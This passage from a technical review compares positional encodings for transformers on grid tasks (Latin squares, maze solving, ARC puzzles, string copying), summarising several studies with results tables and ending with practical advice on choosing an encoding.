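The networks are simple enough that a researcher could directly test whether they use the table as a map, by swapping the position vectors of two cells in a trained network without moving the symbols. If the network uses the table this way, it should give the answer to the puzzle with those two symbols swapped. Swapping the vectors of two whole rows should not change the answer, because a Latin square remains valid when its rows change order.

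The second prediction also shows a limit of the task. Latin squares depend on which cells share a row or column, and which rows are neighbours doesn't matter. Finding a path through a maze requires knowing which cells are adjacent, so an encoding that only labels rows and columns could do well in this study and still be inadequate for mazes.

Learned encodings may be most useful when nobody knows the right layout. Ito and colleagues also trained transformers to predict missing activity in 360 regions of the human brain, whose order in the input is arbitrary. Learned encodings with small starting values had the lowest error, and relative encodings did worst. The vectors learned from small starting values also grouped the regions into networks that neuroscientists had already identified.

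### Rounded angles in long maze lists

Even the number of bits used for an encoding can affect accuracy. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, trained transformers to write a maze's solution from a list of its connections, with one token per cell. They mainly studied the training objective. Language models usually learn to predict each token from the ones before it. The alternative, MLM-U, hides a random share of the solution path, from none to all of it, and the network has to fill in the hidden steps using the maze and the visible part of the path.

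With 8 million parameters and 100,000 training mazes, the two objectives produced the following shares of completely correct paths:

| Grid | Next token | MLM-U |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10×10 | 45.2% | 100% |
| 20×20 | 20.6% | 100% |
| 30×30 | 18.8% | 93.8% |

The two networks being compared differ in architecture as well as training objective. The MLM-U network has a separate encoder and decoder, but Nolte and colleagues used a standard decoder for next-token prediction because it worked better for that objective.

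Storing the MLM-U network's rotary encoding with 16 bits instead of 32 reduced its accuracy on the 30×30 mazes from 93.8% to 40%. In a smaller experiment, the 16-bit networks could not memorise 100 mazes of 25×25 cells or more, while the 32-bit networks reached 100% accuracy. The paths from the 16-bit networks mostly followed the correct route but left out some cells and repeated others.

Rounding can explain this. A 16-bit number has 11 significant binary digits, so the gap between one representable number and the next doubles at every power of two:

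| Size of the number | Gap | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 32 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 2 | 1 |

An angle between 512 and 1,024 radians can therefore be wrong by up to 0.25 radians, or about 14°. The fastest rotation plane avoids this error because it turns by one radian per token, so at index 900 its angle is exactly 900, which 16 bits can represent. The slower planes have fractional angles, which may have to be rounded. Each head in this network has 32 numbers and therefore 16 planes. With the standard speeds, the third plane turns by 0.316 radians per token. Its angles at indices 2,001 and 2,002 should be 632.77 and 633.09, but in 16 bits both become 633.

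The same limit applies to all the planes. At index m, the angles of neighbouring tokens differ by 1/m of their size, while adjacent 16-bit numbers differ by between 1/2,048 and 1/1,024 of theirs. Neighbours therefore always have different angles below index 1,024, but beyond index 2,048 every plane gives some neighbours the same angle.

Larger mazes reach these indices because the network rotates by a token's place in the list, not by the cell's row and column. A loop-free 30×30 maze has 899 connections. At four tokens each, as in the library that generated the mazes, the list is 3,596 tokens long, and the path follows it. The list is 1,596 tokens long for a 20×20 maze and 2,496 for a 25×25 maze, so it passes 2,048 between those sizes. This agrees well with the size at which the 16-bit networks failed, although Nolte and colleagues do not say at which step the rounding occurs.

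The network's design makes it especially sensitive to such errors. Its decoder starts from the same trained vector for every step of the path, so only the rotation distinguishes one step from the next. If two steps have the same angles in all planes, the decoder must make the same prediction for both when given the same visible tokens. That would produce the kind of error Nolte and colleagues saw, in which one cell appears twice and another is missing.

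Even at full precision, networks trained on 20×20 mazes with MLM-U solved none of the 10×10 mazes, but they solved all of them when the researchers placed each one in the corner of a random 20×20 maze. A 10×10 maze has 99 connections instead of 399, which puts the path much closer to the start of the list. The larger maze restores the list length the network saw in training, but it also restores the familiar content. No network solved mazes larger than those it was trained on. Rotary encoding may have helped Terry with longer lists, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will generalize to other maze sizes.

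### When the input format changes too

Studies that redesign the input along with the encoding have produced larger gains. In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network for each of 400 puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. They used a million examples per puzzle and one token per cell. A standard vision transformer with a learned one-dimensional table solved 18% of the test examples. Their redesigned input raised this to 66%, and their final network, ViTARC, solved 75%.

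The standard network had trouble with grids of different widths, and many of its outputs had the wrong dimensions. It received each grid row by row at its true width, with padding tokens only at the end, so the same trained vector had to represent different cells on different grids.

Accuracy rose from 18% to 66% after three changes. The researchers padded every grid to the same height and width before flattening it, added tokens that mark the ends of rows and the edges of the grid, and replaced the learned table with sinusoids for row and column. Removing the border tokens lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on a sample of 100 puzzles. Li, Xu and colleagues call the padding a key driver of the improvement. Once all grids have the same width, an ordinary learned table could also learn their layout, as it did in the Latin-square experiment, so the 48-point gain can't be credited to the sinusoids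 alone. Training the network with the new padding and the old table would show how much the sinusoids contribute.

The step from 66% to 75% is mostly about position. ViTARC multiplies the content and position vectors by trained weights before adding them, so that training can set their balance. It also gives each cell the number of the object it belongs to, which a separate program finds. Finally, it lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance on the grid:

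score = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d − r · (rows apart + columns apart)

The slope r is fixed, with one value for cells earlier in the sequence and another for later ones. On a grid ten cells wide, the cell directly above is ten tokens back but only one step away. With r = 0.5, a penalty based on sequence distance would be 5, while the penalty based on grid distance is 0.5. The grid-based penalty therefore gives the cell above about 90 times as much weight before the softmax normalizes the weights.

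Removing this penalty lowered accuracy more than removing either of the other additions, and left the network less accurate than the 66% version. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the object numbers, which take up dimensions that the row and column codes would otherwise use. The result is the study's best evidence for a particular encoding, because the input stays the same. It also shows that adding one kind of positional information can weaken another.

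Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026), in *COGITAO*, tested a similar design on larger grids. Their networks had about 1.2 million parameters and learned to transform objects, for example by moving or rotating them, on grids with sides of 10 to 15 cells. The researchers then tested them on grids with sides of 16 to 20:

| Network | Positional encoding | Training sizes | Larger grids |
|---|---|---|---|
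| Standard transformer | learned, by sequence index | 82.0% | 2.1% |
| LLaDA | rotary | 98.5% | 62.4% |
| Looped transformer | two-dimensional sinusoids and rotary | 92.6% | 54.9% |
| Grid-TF | two-dimensional sinusoids, object numbers and rotary | 98.0% | 77.0% |

The standard transformer probably failed because, during training, it used its table's vectors for the outer rows and columns only for padding. This would be the same kind of problem Stan had with unfamiliar indices.

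The other three networks are harder to compare because they differ in more than their encodings. Grid-TF, which is based on ViTARC, also has border tokens, dropout and six extra tokens for storing global information, which the standard transformer lacks. LLaDA fills in the whole output over 32 rounds, and the looped transformer applies one block repeatedly for a learned number of rounds. The looped network has two-dimensional sinusoids but did worse on larger grids than LLaDA, which has only rotary encoding, so the encoding alone does not determine the ranking.

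The scores for larger grids are also somewhat optimistic. During training, the researchers kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on a validation set drawn from the harder test conditions. A user without examples of larger grids could not select a version this way.

Better spatial encodings did not help the networks generalize to new combinations of two familiar transformations, which requires more than knowing where the objects are. None of the networks solved more than 0.1% of these examples, although the best solved about 80% of the familiar combinations.

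### A map in working memory

Another approach leaves the text input unchanged and adds a two-dimensional memory. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, trained networks to predict where an agent will be after several moves. The networks receive a small maze drawn with text characters and a list of moves, but no intermediate positions. Some mazes contain keys, and others contain rivers that carry the agent along.

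The baseline is a causal transformer that reads the drawing one byte at a time, with a learned encoding for the sequence index. Potapov compared it with a network that places the characters on a canvas and gives each character a row embedding and a column embedding. The network updates the canvas after every move, and attention passes information between the cells. The training signal comes only from the final position, so the network has to learn how to use the canvas.

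A third network tests whether extra memory is enough. It has additional memory cells without any spatial arrangement. The canvas network itself has two versions. In one, the part that writes the answer can read both the text and the canvas, and in the other it can read only the canvas:

| Maze and number of moves | Baseline | Unarranged memory | Canvas and text | Canvas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
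| 3×3 with keys, 4 moves | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 100% |
| 4×4 with keys, 2 moves | 95.1% | 88.6% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 3×4 with rivers, 2 moves | 88.1% | 86.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% |

The unarranged memory did worse than the baseline in all three cases, so the canvas network's advantage doesn't come from additional memory alone. Access to the text lowered the canvas network's accuracy, even though the text contains everything needed for the answer. On the 3×3 mazes, this access removed the advantage entirely. This is probably because the network can then fit some training examples directly from the text and learns less about updating the canvas. A spatial memory may therefore have little effect if the network can bypass it.

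Potapov did not match the networks' sizes, and the canvas differs from the unarranged memory in both its layout and how it is updated. Testing a canvas with shuffled row and column embeddings would separate the effects of these two differences. The mazes in this comparison have at most 16 cells, and Potapov used the same validation set to select models and to compare them. The results support using a map-like memory to predict moves, but they don't show whether it would help on a 30×30 maze.

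The baseline needed more data on larger grids, which suggests that a text sequence makes them harder to learn. For single moves, about 2,200 examples were enough for perfect accuracy on 3×3 mazes with keys. On 4×5 mazes, a similar number gave 82.5%, and perfect accuracy required about 6,800. The rules for moving are the same on both grids, but the cell above is a different number of characters back in the text.

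### Rows and columns in text

Large language models have the same difficulty with any grid written as text. In a maze drawn with one token per cell and a line break after every row, the cell above is W + 1 tokens back, where W is the width. A model with ordinary rotary encoding has to work out W before it can find that cell. Li, Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language models solve far fewer grid puzzles when the movements are vertical instead of horizontal. The puzzles' rules are equally simple in both directions, but a horizontal neighbour is always one token away.

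*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with the same structure by asking GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of two symbols and to turn lists of numbers into Python lists. All three models made mistakes on many inputs well within their context windows. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to far below 50%.

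If three tokens separate a string of n symbols from its copy, each copied symbol comes n + 3 tokens after its original. That distance is 103 tokens for a string of 100 symbols and 1,003 for a string of 1,000. A model can avoid calculating the distance by finding where the last few symbols appeared earlier and copying the symbol that came next. This shortcut fails when the string repeats itself. In a test on 1,000-symbol strings built from a repeating block, all three models became less accurate as the repetition became more exact.

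Wen and colleagues conclude that the models mix the two methods. Their evidence about the mechanism comes from small rotary transformers. In one failed copy, the last layer attended to the correct position but also to nearby wrong ones at regular intervals. They also prove that one layer with rotary encoding can't copy every string of up to five symbols, while two layers can. Larger models can therefore represent the correct method, but training doesn't reliably produce it.

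The proposed remedy, 2D-RoPE, treats text as a grid. A token's row is the number of line breaks before it, and its column is its place in the line. 2D-RoPE then rotates the queries and keys by row and column, as in the axial encoding for images. If the copy starts on a new line, each symbol is one row below its original at a fixed column offset, whatever the length of the string.

Changing the encoding made a large difference in small models trained only to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. One-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied strings more than 1,000 times as long as those in training without error, and 12-layer models copied strings 100 times as long. Models with standard encodings failed on much shorter strings. The advantage largely disappeared when another symbol replaced the line break, because the rows were no longer marked. A variant that learns when to start a new row still worked.

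The comparison with the large models is less controlled, because Wen and colleagues trained their 1.4-billion-parameter 2D-RoPE model specifically to copy but only prompted the commercial models. As a partial control, they trained Qwen3-8B, a standard 8-billion-parameter model, on the same copying data. It still made errors, but its earlier training also differed from that of the 2D-RoPE model. Wen and colleagues did not change the encoding of any commercial model, so the claim that positional encoding causes those models' failures remains a conjecture.

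They did not test mazes either. 2D-RoPE should suit a maze drawn in text, since the cell above would always be one row up in the same column. Mazes also contain many repeated patterns, such as stretches of wall, which would mislead a model that searches for similar surroundings. But 2D-RoPE counts tokens, so the columns line up only if every row splits into tokens the same way. It would help little with a maze given as a list of connections, because a line's place in the list has nothing to do with the maze's layout.

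This account could also explain why Gemini-2.5-Flash does much better on connection lists than on character grids, although the formats differ in other ways too. A connection list names both cells in each connection, so the model does not have to find the neighbour by counting tokens. Inserting each character's row and column next to it would be a simple test of this account, because it supplies the coordinates without changing the model.

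### Choosing an encoding

For a grid of known shape, the encoding should start from each cell's row and column. Fixed two-dimensional sinusoids have no parameters to train and had the highest accuracy on the Latin squares. A learned table is a reasonable alternative if the grid size is always the same and every position occurs in training with real content. The table should start from small values, though the exact values matter less with weight decay. When the layout is unknown, a learned table is the better option.

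If grids vary in size, the same index can refer to different cells, so this is the first thing to check. Padding every grid to a common width before flattening it, or calculating the encoding directly from coordinates, prevents this. Border tokens help the network find the edge. A learned table is a poor choice for grids larger than those in training because some of its vectors will be untrained. A two-dimensional rotary encoding or a penalty for grid distance has no untrained vectors, but the COGITAO results show that accuracy can still fall by 20 points or more. Training on several sizes and placing small grids at varying offsets would also be sensible.

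The task also determines which offsets the encoding needs to express. Axial rotation is enough for moves along rows and columns, while a task with diagonal moves may benefit from the mixed rotation of Heo and colleagues. If the answer depends on a cell's absolute position, a network with a purely relative encoding must infer that position from the borders. Combining the relative encoding with coordinates at the input, as ViTARC and Grid-TF do, avoids this.

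If the input is a shuffled list of connections, a token's place in the list can't be used to assign it two-dimensional coordinates. The encoding has to show which cells belong to the same connection, and rotary encoding does this in the same way throughout the list. Its angles should be calculated in 32-bit precision, which adds little overhead because the rest of the network can stay at 16-bit. If the input is a series of moves, an encoding that adds up movements, such as MapFormer's, fits better.

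Users of an existing language model can't change its encoding, but they can change the input. Naming the cells is safer than relying on character alignment. If a drawing is necessary, each row should have its own line, and every cell should take the same number of tokens. Users can easily check the token counts with the model's tokenizer.

Anyone who compares encodings should keep the padding, tokens and architecture the same, tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for each encoding, and train with several seeds. Random position codes are a useful control because they show how much the network gains from just being able to tell cells apart. The test set should include wider grids, taller grids and rotated copies, since an encoding based on the sequence index can look adequate until the width changes.
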